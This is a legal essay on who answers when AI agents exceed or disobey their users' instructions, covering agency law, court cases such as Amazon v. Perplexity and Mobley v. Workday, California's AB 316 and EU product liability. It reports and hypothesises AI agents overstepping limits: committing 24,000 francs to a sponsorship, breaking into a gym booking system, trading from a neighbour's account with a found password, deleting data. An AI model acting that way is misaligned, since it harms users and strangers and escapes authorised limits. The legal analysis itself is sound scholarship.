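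Suppose a user leaves for a week in January and tells the home-control system to turn everything off. Three hours later the forecast changes to a hard frost, and the user is on a plane without internet. Running the heating on low until the user lands fits the emergency rule well. It would not fit if the user had said, "Turn the heating off even if it freezes, I've drained the pipes," because the user would then have foreseen the frost and given an instruction for it.

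The angry email does not qualify, because its author is at the keyboard and can be asked. The Davos sponsorship does not qualify either. Heyneman was asleep, but the rule only protects what a principal already has and does not extend to attractive opportunities. AI agents will also meet the rule's conditions less often than Victorian railways did, because an AI agent can message its user within a second. Still, the rule offers a defensible basis for departing from instructions to protect the user, even without prior consent, if the system tried and failed to reach the user and does no more than the danger requires.

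### Why a program is not an agent

According to a comment to section 1.04 of the 2006 Restatement, computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them", and a program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". Under the Restatement's definitions, an agent has to be a person, which can include a company but not software, and has to agree to the relationship. Gabison and Xian (2025) argue in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that current AI agents cannot agree to such a relationship.

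In *Governing AI Agents*, the law professor Noam Kolt points out that the words "at present" leave room for a different rule as technology advances. He adds that the drafters cited only one article in support and none of the earlier scholarship against their position. Scholars remain divided. Matthew Scherer observes that agency law has always expected agents to use discretion, and sometimes to act directly against instructions. Anthony Bellia argues that a relationship between a person and a bot would be unrecognisable as one between principal and agent. Samir Chopra and Laurence White take a middle position, arguing that the case for applying agency law grows stronger as a system becomes more autonomous.

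Simon Chesterman draws the opposite conclusion from that last argument. A principal is generally not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority, so agency law would stop helping exactly when an autonomous system causes the most trouble. This objection is serious for victims but less so for users, who may want a rule under which an unauthorised act does not bind them.

Kolt uses agency law mainly to identify problems and does not propose applying it directly. He doubts that its usual remedies would work on software. Principals influence human agents by sharing profits, watching them and threatening to sue, but an AI agent does not, by default, value money or freedom, and it may act too fast for anyone to watch. The usual problem also differs from the wrong motives of a disloyal chief executive. An AI system that gives a customer false information about a refund may simply be incompetent,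 and a duty of loyalty would do little about that. A duty has an effect only if the developer designs the system to comply with it, and the law has to give the developer a reason to do so.

### The Davos sponsorship again

An American court applying the agency rules to Heyneman's AI agent by analogy would begin with actual authority, though Swiss law might well govern the real sponsorship. Sending texts was plainly incidental to arranging a speaking slot, and perhaps offering to pay for coffee was too. But a reasonable assistant would not assume that the founder of a very small startup wanted to spend 24,000 francs. Unless Heyneman had said something like "whatever it takes", the AI agent had no actual authority to spend that much. Yao reaches the same conclusion.

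The organisers could then argue apparent authority. Under section 2.03, an agent without actual authority can bind the principal if the other side reasonably believes the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to something the principal communicated. The agent's own assurances are not enough, so the argument should fail if the businessman relied only on what the AI agent texted him. It would probably succeed if Heyneman had written beforehand that his assistant "handles all our contracts".

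A principal can also be bound by ratification, which the American Law Institute defines as "the affirmance of a prior act done by another", with the same effect as authority given in advance. People can ratify by words or by conduct. Heyneman said that he could not pay, which is the opposite of affirming the deal, and the nearly 4,000 euros he later paid to attend looks like a new agreement. The result would have been different if he had let the organisers list his company among the sponsors, because a principal cannot keep the benefits of a transaction and refuse to pay for them.

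Ratification also generally requires knowledge of the important facts. The Institute's definition comes from its report on a federal appeal over an unlawful text-message advertisement. The claimant argued that five companies had ratified a message sent by a marketing firm. The court disagreed. The one company that had hired the firm did not know the firm was breaking the law, and ordinary marketing gave it no reason to investigate. By the same reasoning, a user who has not read an AI agent's log does not ratify the actions recorded in it, although a user who ignores obvious signs of trouble might.

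Heyneman would therefore probably owe nothing for the sponsorship. But if the Comment to section 1.04 is taken literally, the AI agent was his instrument, and its messages were his, much as if he had typed them. A uniform statute in force in nearly every state lets software form a contract without human review. Heyneman would then need another ground for avoiding the contract, such as proof that the businessman had reason to know of a mistake.

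Agency law would also recognise the wrong done to Heyneman. A human assistant who had agreed to the sponsorship would have breached section 8.09 and would owe him his losses, and the economic loss rule would not bar his claim. The assistant would also be liable to the organisers, because a person who claims to have authority implicitly promises that they have it. Product law would probably reject Heyneman's claim against Shortwave, and it does not address whether he owed the organisers anything.

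However, both of those claims are against the assistant, and an AI agent cannot pay. Agency law is better than product law for deciding whether Heyneman is bound, but he or the organisers can get compensation under it only if a company takes the AI agent's place as defendant.

### Lior's employer analogy

Most scholars who favour the agent view are concerned more with injured strangers than with disappointed users. Under section 7.07, an employer is liable for an employee's torts within the scope of employment, and disobedience alone does not take an act outside that scope. If a driver ignores the company's ban on speeding to finish a delivery and hits a cyclist, the company is liable. An act falls outside the scope only when it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee does not intend to serve any purpose of the employer. An AI system's overstep almost always falls within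 the scope, because the system takes the unauthorised step in pursuit of the user's goal.

Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, builds a strict liability rule on this doctrine. She compares an AI system to an employee who has no money, which leaves the human principal to pay, whether or not the principal was careless. She defends the rule on the practical ground that the victim can do little to guard against someone else's AI system, while the principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use it. She also considers comparing AI systems to products, animals, slaves and electronic persons, and argues that each comparison leads to a search for the human in control.

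This answers the objection that an AI system has no assets. Few employees could pay for a serious accident either, and the law makes employers liable partly for that reason. The problem was more severe under Roman law. *Operational Agency* describes how a master could give a slave a fund to manage, the *peculium*. The master owed the full amount of any deal the slave made on his orders, but no more than the fund was worth if the deal merely related to the fund.

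A prepaid account for an AI agent would work in a similar way. A merchant dealing with an agent that controls $500 could check the balance and refuse a larger order. A cyclist injured by an AI system can't check the balance beforehand, so limiting liability to the money in the account makes sense for contracts but not for accidents. Giving the system its own money could also backfire. Matthew Oliver, quoted in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that a program designed to guard its own resources would have a conflict of interest whenever it worked for someone else.

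### Whether software can commit a tort

An employer is liable for an employee's act only if the act was a tort, which is a breach of a legal duty. Software has no legal duties, so it cannot commit a tort. The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* compares telling AI systems to follow the law with telling cows or rocks to follow it.

A court could get around the problem by asking whether the AI agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it. The Institute accepts that this approach is easy to implement and close to how people already talk, but prefers to impose real duties on AI agents without giving them any rights. Its main reason is that AI agents will become harder to compare with humans. An AI agent may soon deal with hundreds of people at once, copy itself, or erase its own memory, and a jury would struggle to imagine a person doing the same.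 A second reason is that the comparison fails for any new law that applies only to AI systems, since no human could break it.

For the departures described so far, the pretence seems good enough, because jurors know what it means for a person to break into a booking system or wipe another company's records. Real duties for AI agents would become more useful as the agents become stranger, but a human or a company would still have to pay when an agent breached one.

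A related difficulty is that some torts require intention, and Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI systems as risky agents without intentions. *Governing AI Agents* summarises their argument that courts can still impose liability by ascribing intentions to such systems or by judging conduct against objective standards. They add that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human. For example, a gym that replaces its booking clerk with software should owe its customers as much care as before. The principle is appealing because it holds the user or company to a familiar standard without requiring anyone to decide what the software intended.

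Daniel Gervais, a law professor at Vanderbilt, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, go further and try to say when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, summarise their white paper. Courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to corporations, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay therefore think the problem dissolves once lawyers understand intent "functionally rather than metaphysically". They propose five factors:

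- how far the system's conduct went beyond what a human directed
- whether it kept pursuing a goal past obstacles
- whether its designers meant it to win trust or emotional engagement
- how hard its behaviour is to explain
- where it operates, including whether its users are vulnerable

If the allegations are right, the fitness class case scores highly on at least the first two factors, because the AI agent got past both a full class and a locked booking system. It is harder to see why opacity should count towards intent. Conduct is not more deliberate because nobody can explain it, although that may be a good reason to make the developer bear the risk. The factors seem to combine two questions, whether the system acted purposefully and whether someone should be held responsible for what it did.

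Gervais and Nay would use an AI system's functional intent only to attribute responsibility to developers, deployers or users, not to the system itself. They separate whether something is a legal person from whose conduct its acts count as. A court would still have to choose among the developers, deployers and users.

### Whose employee it is

The employer analogy could make the user pay for harm caused by the developer's design. Suppose someone pays $20 a month for an AI agent and asks it to get them into a sold-out gym class. The agent breaks into the booking system, and the gym spends $30,000 on repairs. If the law treats the user as the agent's employer, the user is strictly liable for the full amount, despite having given a one-sentence instruction and having no way to inspect the software.

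Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, however, an agent is an employee only if the principal controls, or has the right to control, "the manner and means" of the work. The user of an AI agent usually chooses the task and little else. The developer trains the model, writes the rules that take priority over the user's instructions and decides which actions need approval.

Courts have had to decide before which of two possible employers is liable for a worker's negligence. In *Mersey Docks v. Coggins & Griffith* (1946), a harbour authority had hired out a crane with its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver negligently injured a man. The stevedores could tell the driver which cargo to lift but not how to work the crane. The House of Lords held the harbour authority liable, even though the hire contract described the driver as the stevedores' servant. An AI developer looks much more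 like the harbour authority than the stevedores. The case also suggests that terms of service making the user responsible for everything need not settle who is liable to an injured stranger.

Lior speaks of those in control of the AI system, which allows this reading. *Governing AI Agents* proposes allocating liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. Both considerations will often favor holding the developer liable, but they may not if, for example, a deployer removed an approval step or a company with its own engineers gave the AI agent administrator passwords.

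Users can also be liable for their own carelessness. Gabison and Xian adapt two existing claims, negligent selection and negligent supervision. A firm that uses a general-purpose chatbot to order structural steel might be liable for choosing it, and a firm that never checks the orders might be liable for failing to supervise it. Gabison and Xian think negligent supervision is the better claim when the AI agent recruits other AI agents for parts of a job, since the user did not choose those agents.

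Gabison and Xian also explain why many scholars would hold the provider liable: users may be unable to recognise or fix a defect. Providers object that they cannot anticipate every use and so cannot estimate the risk. Gabison and Xian suggest that the two sides divide the risk by contract, once courts or legislators have made clear who bears it by default. That could work between businesses, but a consumer who clicks "accept" is not really negotiating.

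### Yao's three types of interaction

Yao sorts the steps of an interaction into three types instead of choosing one employer for every case. In pure tool use, the human controls each step, and ordinary product law applies. In collaborative planning, the human and the AI system each supply part of the plan. In autonomous drift, the system adopts a goal that nobody gave it.

Collaborative planning has two forms. If the user sets the goal and the AI agent chooses the means, Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor. A homeowner who hires a builder is generally not liable for the builder's careless methods, and on this view the user is not automatically liable for the agent's. Responsibility falls on the developer or deployer that gave the agent such wide powers. If the AI system gives advice and a human acts on it, Yao compares the human to a professional relying on a consultant.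 A lawyer who files invented cases from a chatbot bears most of the blame if the chatbot displayed a warning to check its citations, and less if it presented them as genuine.

To classify a harmful step, a court would look in the interaction log for a chain of subgoals linking it to the user's objective. It would also ask whether the AI agent's permissions covered the step, and whether the agent took a high-risk action, such as an irreversible act or a legal commitment, without confirmation. The Davos sponsorship falls under collaborative planning, because agreeing to pay was a means to the goal Heyneman had set. The lack of confirmation counts against whoever designed or deployed the AI agent, unless Heyneman had knowingly given it blanket authority to make contracts.

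Yao analyzes drift using the law on employees who stray from their work. An employer remains liable when a delivery driver goes two streets out of the way for coffee, which is a detour, but not when the driver goes to another city to see a friend, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao treats a drifting companion chatbot as being on a frolic, so the user's responsibility ends and the developer becomes liable for a design that let the system leave the shared plan without checking back.

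The comparison is imperfect because a chatbot has no private purpose, as a driver on a frolic does. Yao's test instead relies on a missing chain in the log. That is easier to check, but the developer or deployer usually controls the log, and a fluent system could record a plausible subgoal for almost any action. Yao would treat missing or self-serving records as evidence of defective design and, where appropriate, shift the burden of proof to whoever controlled them.

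### When the detour leaves nobody to sue

When an employer is not liable because its driver was on a frolic (a departure from work for the driver's own purposes), the victim can still sue the driver. An AI system has no equivalent person to sue, so Yao proposes that the victim sue the developer under strict product liability for a design defect. But design claims are mostly not strict in practice, and they do not cover every kind of loss.

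Suppose a user asks an AI agent to sell some old furniture online. The agent drifts into share trading, uses a password it finds in a shared folder, and loses $15,000 from a neighbour's brokerage account. The user is not vicariously liable, because this was a frolic. The neighbour's product claim probably fails because the loss is purely economic, and the AI agent has no money. The neighbour therefore recovers nothing without proving that the user or the developer was negligent. Yao acknowledges that the framework identifies who should be liable but not how victims get compensated, and suggests insurance or no-fault funds where the liable party cannot pay. But liability insurance would not help the neighbour, because it pays only when the policyholder is liable.

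The contractor comparison creates a similar risk. Oliver warns that if less control means less liability, operators can protect themselves by not controlling their AI systems. Yao partly addresses this concern by counting a knowing grant of broad autonomy against the user. Ayres and Balkin's principle would also help, since a person who would have to supervise a human trader could not escape that duty by using software. Lee and colleagues describe a California statute that bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but the claimant must still prove the rest of the case.

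Treating the developer as the employer would close more of the gap. An AI system has no personal affairs, so a developer could rarely argue that its system was pursuing them instead of doing its job. If the law also treated the unauthorised trades as a tort, the neighbour could recover the $15,000 from the developer without proving a design defect. The developer would object that this makes it an insurer for every user's conduct. That objection would be a good one if the user had told the AI agent to use the neighbour's password, but much weaker if the user had only asked it to sell a sofa.

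## What courts have said: tool, agent or separate actor

Judges have written much less than scholars about whether an AI system is its user's agent. In August 2026 a federal appeals court observed that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on who is responsible for what AI agents do. A handful of courts have still had to classify a system because the classification affected how a statute or a rule of contract law applied, and their classifications differ.

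### A shopping assistant as a tool

Perplexity, an AI startup, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant. When a user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store. Perplexity chose not to use the identifying label (a "user-agent string") that would have let Amazon recognise the Assistant and block it.

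Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The federal Act applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization. A trial judge thought the case was close but granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set aside the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). According to the law firm ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026), the court focused on who had accessed Amazon's computers rather than on whether Perplexity had authorization, a familiar issue in such suits.

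Both sides argued largely by analogy. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a shopper's address at checkout without making Apple the shopper. Amazon replied that Perplexity had likened the Assistant to an efficient human shopper, and that Perplexity should be held responsible for the Assistant's autonomous steps because Perplexity's servers direct them. At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers, according to a Reuters report on Stockopedia.

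Judge Milan Smith, writing for the court, began with the word "whoever", which covers people and companies. He wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so someone else must have done the accessing. Smith held that it was the user, because the user's browser exchanged data with Amazon's servers and Perplexity's servers did not.

An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), worked against Perplexity. Power Ventures ran a website that combined people's social media contacts. With its users' permission, it caused messages to go out on Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held it liable. Smith distinguished that case mainly because the earlier judges had assumed without discussion that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. He also relied on the rule that courts read an ambiguous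 criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and he worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a crime.

The ruling decides only that Amazon was unlikely to win. It leaves open whether Perplexity might, on other facts, control the Assistant closely enough to count as entering Amazon's computers itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray tells developers that the outcome depended on how Perplexity had built its product, and that an AI agent that contacts a shop's servers directly may be treated differently. Some AI agents already browse from their developer's own machines. A shopper would probably not know or care which machine sent the request, so the machine's identity is a strange basis for a general theory of responsibility. It makes more sense in an anti-hacking statute, where the issue is who entered the computer.

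Smith added that the court was not deciding whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims". A developer therefore cannot cite the case to show that users are liable for everything its AI agent does. If anything, the word "tool" helps a product liability claimant, who must show that a company supplied a defective product.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*. On 10 September, the court rejected Amazon's latest bid to keep the Assistant out and left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

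### If the Assistant had ignored its user

The court described the Assistant as carrying out its users' requests. Suppose instead that a user types, "Compare kettle prices, but stay out of my account," and the Assistant opens the account and orders a $60 kettle. The Assistant is still a tool, but the Act requires intention, and it would be odd to say that the user intentionally entered a part of the site they had told the Assistant to avoid.

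Responsibility would not automatically pass to Perplexity. The court found that Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's site because its servers never exchanged data with Amazon's, and that would still be true. Perhaps nobody would have "intentionally accessed" the account. That result is tolerable in a statute that also defines a crime, since the law seldom punishes people for accidents.

Perplexity's own argument would be harder to sustain, though, if the Assistant disobeyed its user. Perplexity told the court that the Assistant has no intent apart from what the user directs. If the user directed the opposite of what the Assistant did, the direction must have come from somewhere else, most likely Perplexity's servers. Proof that Perplexity designed the Assistant to open accounts regardless of users' instructions would be good evidence of control, which Smith left undecided, but proof of a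 mere error would not. Under this statute, then, a developer faces a greater risk of liability for a departure it planned than for one it tried to prevent, which is the reverse of the position for manufacturing defects.

The same reasoning applies to the Australian whose AI agent allegedly hacked a gym's booking system. If an American court treated him as the person who accessed the gym's computer, he would be liable under the Act only if he had meant to get in without permission. Asking the agent for a place in a full class would not be enough. The Medicare portal breach is different because OpenAI was running the model itself, so there was no outside user whom a court could treat as the person who accessed the portal.

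In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman asks what the ruling means for users if Perplexity is not liable. A footnote in the opinion confirms that Amazon can still control access through its terms of service. A person can generally breach a contract without meaning to, so a user who told the Assistant to follow Amazon's terms might still be in breach if it did not. Goldman also expects courts to look more closely at what the provider does to help its users. At some "undefined and currently invisible line", he writes, the provider will become the legally relevant actor. A provider whose system overrides its users seems likely to cross that line.

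### A software vendor as the employer's agent

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and every employer rejected him. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection less than an hour later. He sued Workday but none of the employers.

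Federal job discrimination laws apply to employers, and they define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2024), Workday argued that these laws did not cover it because it only sold software. Judge Rita Lin let the claim proceed. She reasoned that a company can be liable as an employer's agent when it takes on one of the employer's traditional functions, and that Mobley's allegations, if true, showed that employers had given Workday such a function, rejecting applicants. The law firm Seyfarth called the theory novel.

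Lin applied the word "agent" to Workday, a company that can sign contracts and pay damages. This avoids the objection that software cannot consent to act for anyone. She did not think it mattered that the company did the work by computer, because the statutes do not distinguish "an automated agent" from "a live human one". She rejected the label "employment agency" because Mobley had not adequately alleged that Workday finds candidates for employers.

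Not every vendor becomes an agent in this way. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet program. If an employer sorts applicants by date of birth and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet only carries out the employer's rule. According to the complaint, Workday's software itself recommended some candidates and rejected others.

At the hearing, Lin gave Workday's lawyer a hypothetical case close to disobedience, in which a vendor secretly designs its tool to screen out people who attended historically black colleges. The employers who use the tool do not know this, so they have not discriminated intentionally. Unless the vendor is liable as their agent, it appears that nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. Lin called this "the very gap that the agency theory is intended to address". The possibility of a system acting against its user's wishes was therefore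 one of her reasons for holding the vendor responsible.

In June 2026 she went further under California law, rejecting Workday's argument that its liability must depend on its customers' liability, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. As an agent, Workday is directly responsible for its own conduct. If an employer told the software to disregard gaps in a candidate's work history and the software rejected people for those gaps anyway, Workday could not avoid liability by showing that the employer was blameless.

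Workday has not lost the case, as both rulings concerned what the plaintiffs may try to prove. The company says its tools do not make hiring decisions "in California or anywhere else", according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination part of the suit. In two filings on 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and refuse wider classes that could include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) says the class-action hearing is scheduled for March 2027.

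### Who held the decision

*Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) draws a general test from Lin's reasoning, based on who has the power to decide. Under this test, Workday is an agent because employers gave it the screening decision. In *Walters*, the defamation suit against OpenAI, the journalist chose the question and judged the answer, so he remained the decision-maker and ChatGPT was only a tool.

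The difficult cases involve systems that make recommendations while a human formally decides. Under Chang's approach, the answer would depend on how often recruiters override the software in practice. If they almost never do, its recommendations have the same effect as automatic rejections, and the vendor would be an agent. The same question arises for AI agents whose users approve each step out of habit.

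Chang argues that an employer can be a principal even if it cannot see the software's rules, because agency requires only the right to control, whether or not the principal uses it. Employers can reconfigure Workday's features, overrule its results or cancel the contract. But many subscribers to online services can do the same, so on this argument the control requirement would rarely keep a vendor from being an agent. Courts would then have to distinguish agents from tools almost entirely by whether the customer had delegated a decision.

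Chang also finds support in California's employment regulations of October 2025, which treat a person who performs an employer's traditional function as an agent, even if an automated system does some or all of the work. Chang counts Lin, the state regulators and Mobley's lawyers as three independent sources that have reached the same idea. This overstates their independence, because the regulators finished their text after Lin's order and the lawyers are arguing for their client.

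Lin's approach could help someone like Heyneman. Agency law recognised the wrong done to him but left him with a claim against software that could not pay. If Shortwave, the company, were his agent for arranging the Davos trip, it would owe him a duty to stay within his instructions, and the economic loss rule would not protect it. Shortwave's terms might deny that it is his agent, but Chang notes that the parties' own label does not settle the question. The larger obstacle is that Lin was interpreting statutes that protect job applicants, who are not parties to the contract between Workday and the employer. She did not decide what Workday owes its own customers when its software departs from their instructions.

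### A chatbot as a separate actor

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to its reply, he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, set out on a page linked in the reply, did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt flew and then claimed the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

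Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also held that Moffatt did not have to check one part of the website against another.

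Air Canada had to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Rivers based the award on negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers financial loss even when nobody is hurt. He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He seems to have inferred this largely from the chatbot's wrong answer, as the airline had offered little evidence. An American judge would probably want more evidence of negligence, given the ruling in *Walters* that releasing a system known to make mistakes is not negligent in itself. The Air Canada decision does not bind any other court.

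The chatbot departed from the policy of the airline that deployed it, not from Moffatt's instructions. The airline could not use that departure as a defence against a customer who didn't know about it. Calling the chatbot an "agent" would hardly have helped the airline either, since a company is usually liable for a human clerk's careless statement.

The Air Canada reasoning could be used against Heyneman. His AI agent spoke for him to the Davos organisers, much as the chatbot spoke for the airline, and the organisers did not know what he had told it. But Heyneman had little chance to check what his agent would text to a stranger at night, whereas an airline chooses what goes on its own website, can test it, and invites the public to rely on it.

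### A trading program and its programmer's knowledge

B2C2, a firm that trades cryptocurrency by computer, used an exchange in Singapore run by Quoine. In April 2017 Quoine failed to make some necessary changes to its systems, and the exchange lost its supply of outside prices. B2C2's program had a fallback for when it lacked enough price data, and it offered to sell ether at 10 bitcoin each, when the market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's platform then forced some customers' accounts to buy at roughly 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

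In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued before the Singapore Court of Appeal that the trades were void for mistake. Under Singapore law, that generally requires one side to have known that the other was mistaken about a fundamental term. Computers had made the trades without human involvement, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. Because the program was deterministic, meaning that it always produced the same output from the same input, the court asked what the programmer had known or believed from the time he wrote it until the contracts were formed. He had chosen 10 bitcoin as a precaution and had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake. The court held Quoine liable for breach of contract by four to one.

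The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, thought the majority's approach unsuited to computers. He would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would think on seeing the trades. Such a trader would have realised at once that something had gone badly wrong. His test is easier to apply to AI agents because it does not require anyone to have anticipated the event.

The majority's rule is difficult to apply to modern AI agents because most are not deterministic and nobody writes down in advance what they will do in each situation. The trial judge in *Quoine* had recognised this limit. He compared B2C2's program to a kitchen blender, but said the law might have to develop for computers that could be said to have a mind of their own.

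The other reason is that B2C2's programmer worked for B2C2, so his knowledge was the firm's own. Heyneman's AI agent was written by programmers at Shortwave, who had presumably never thought about Davos. Heyneman had, but he did not write the program, and neither he nor the programmers had the sponsorship in mind. A court that looked only for the programmer's knowledge would find nothing useful, and might do better to ask what the Swiss businessman could reasonably have believed.

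B2C2's program also did what its programmer had designed it to do. The case shows how a court treats a program that produces an absurd result while following its instructions, which is a different problem from a program that departs from them.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under that section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system alleged to have caused harm may not argue, as a defence, that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff".

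Defendants keep their other defences under the statute, and they may still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and the fault of other people. If an AI agent deletes a customer's database after the customer told it not to touch the data, the developer may not argue that it isn't responsible because the AI acted by itself, but it may argue that an intruder altered the agent's settings, that the customer should have kept a backup, or that no careful developer would have predicted the deletion.

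The forbidden argument is close to the last of these. A competent lawyer who cannot argue that the system acted on its own will argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, which describes much the same event. Foreseeability is central to negligence, so the statute restricts defendants least in negligence claims, which are the most common kind. In a true strict liability claim, the product's autonomy would have been a weak defence even without the statute. The statute is probably most useful against the argument that an AI system's unexpected act was a new and independent cause that broke the link between the developer's conduct and the injury.

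The word "used" means the rule covers users as well as companies. If an AI agent injures a stranger while disobeying its user, the user cannot use its autonomy as a defence either, though the stranger would still have to prove that the user was careless or otherwise liable. The statute is less clear about disputes over authority. A user who says, "I never authorised that purchase," is denying that a contract binds them, and a court could well see that as different from saying that the AI caused the harm.

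The best-known defendants have so far had little need to argue that the AI acted alone, the defence that Assembly Bill 316 forbids, because they blame a human. Perplexity said that its users did the shopping, and Workday says that its customers do the hiring. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI pointed to their son's history and his breach of its terms. Smith did not need to mention the statute when deciding Amazon's California claim, and did not, because Perplexity was not arguing that the Assistant had acted alone. The statute may also not cover some of the pending chatbot suits, because California courts usually presume that a new law does not apply to earlier events.

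### Does the label follow the claim?

These decisions look less contradictory when what the courts called the software is considered separately from who they thought was responsible for it. All the courts treated the software as a means by which some person or company acted. They differed over which person or company that was, largely because they were applying different legal rules. Smith was reading a criminal statute, which courts interpret narrowly, and it applied to "whoever" enters a computer. Lin was reading civil rights statutes, which courts interpret broadly, and they expressly covered "any agent". Rivers had to decide who was responsible for a website, and the Singapore judges had to decide who knew about a mistake. In *Garcia*, similarly, the app was a product only for claims about its design.

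Chang would object that one principle, the power to decide, explains the cases better. That principle fits *Mobley* and *Walters* but fits *Perplexity* poorly. A user who asks for "the best kettle under $60" leaves most of the choice to the AI, yet the Ninth Circuit looked at whose browser had contacted Amazon. Chang could reply that the user still chose to shop there, but an employer also chooses to hire, so this may not distinguish *Perplexity* from *Mobley*.

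These four cases therefore suggest that courts choose the label to fit the claim, but the sample is small. Two are early rulings in unfinished litigation, and one is a small claim. They also give little guidance on AI systems that disobey instructions, because no court had to decide that issue.

| Case | Label | Who answered for the act | Was disobedience in issue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Amazon v. Perplexity* (US, 2026) | Tool | The user, for "access" only | No |
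| *Mobley v. Workday* (US, from 2024) | Vendor as the employers' agent | Workday, if the plaintiffs prove their case | Only in the judge's hypothetical |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Canada, 2024) | Part of the airline's website | Air Canada | Not towards the user, but the chatbot contradicted the airline's policy |
| *Quoine v. B2C2* (Singapore, 2020) | Deterministic program | B2C2, through its programmer's knowledge, though Quoine lost the case | No, the program did as its programmer had specified |

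## The European Union's new product liability rules

An American claimant may have to argue for years about whether an AI system is a product. European legislators have settled the question in advance. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), software is a product, and its manufacturer is liable without fault for certain kinds of harm that a defect causes. The Directive replaces one from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May.)

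### National laws and older products

The 27 member states have until 9 December to pass national laws that put the directive into effect. In August, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and that twelve other states had drafts. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany has since passed its law, which applies from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Austria will almost certainly be late, because its government had not yet put a bill to parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). At least four states were therefore ready by early December, and others may have passed laws during the autumn.

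Delay matters because a private claimant generally cannot enforce a directive against a company until national law implements it. An Austrian injured in January would have to sue under the older Austrian law. Judges would interpret that law in line with the Directive as far as the older law's wording allows, and the claimant might also seek compensation from the state for the delay.

An AI system that reached the market in 2025 stays under the old rules even if it injures someone in 2027, unless its developer has substantially modified it since. A software update or the system's own continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification. Unless safety law sets another threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. An update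 that lets a chatbot make payments would probably qualify, but one that makes it slightly better at the same tasks might not.

### Software, services and information

The Directive covers software whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud. A Chinese court classed generative AI as a service and so required the user to prove fault, but a European court could not do the same under the Directive. A company that puts its own brand on someone else's AI system counts as a manufacturer, so many deployers will be liable alongside the developer. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it as part of a business.

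Information is still not a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), a newspaper column had mistakenly recommended leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and hurt her foot. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

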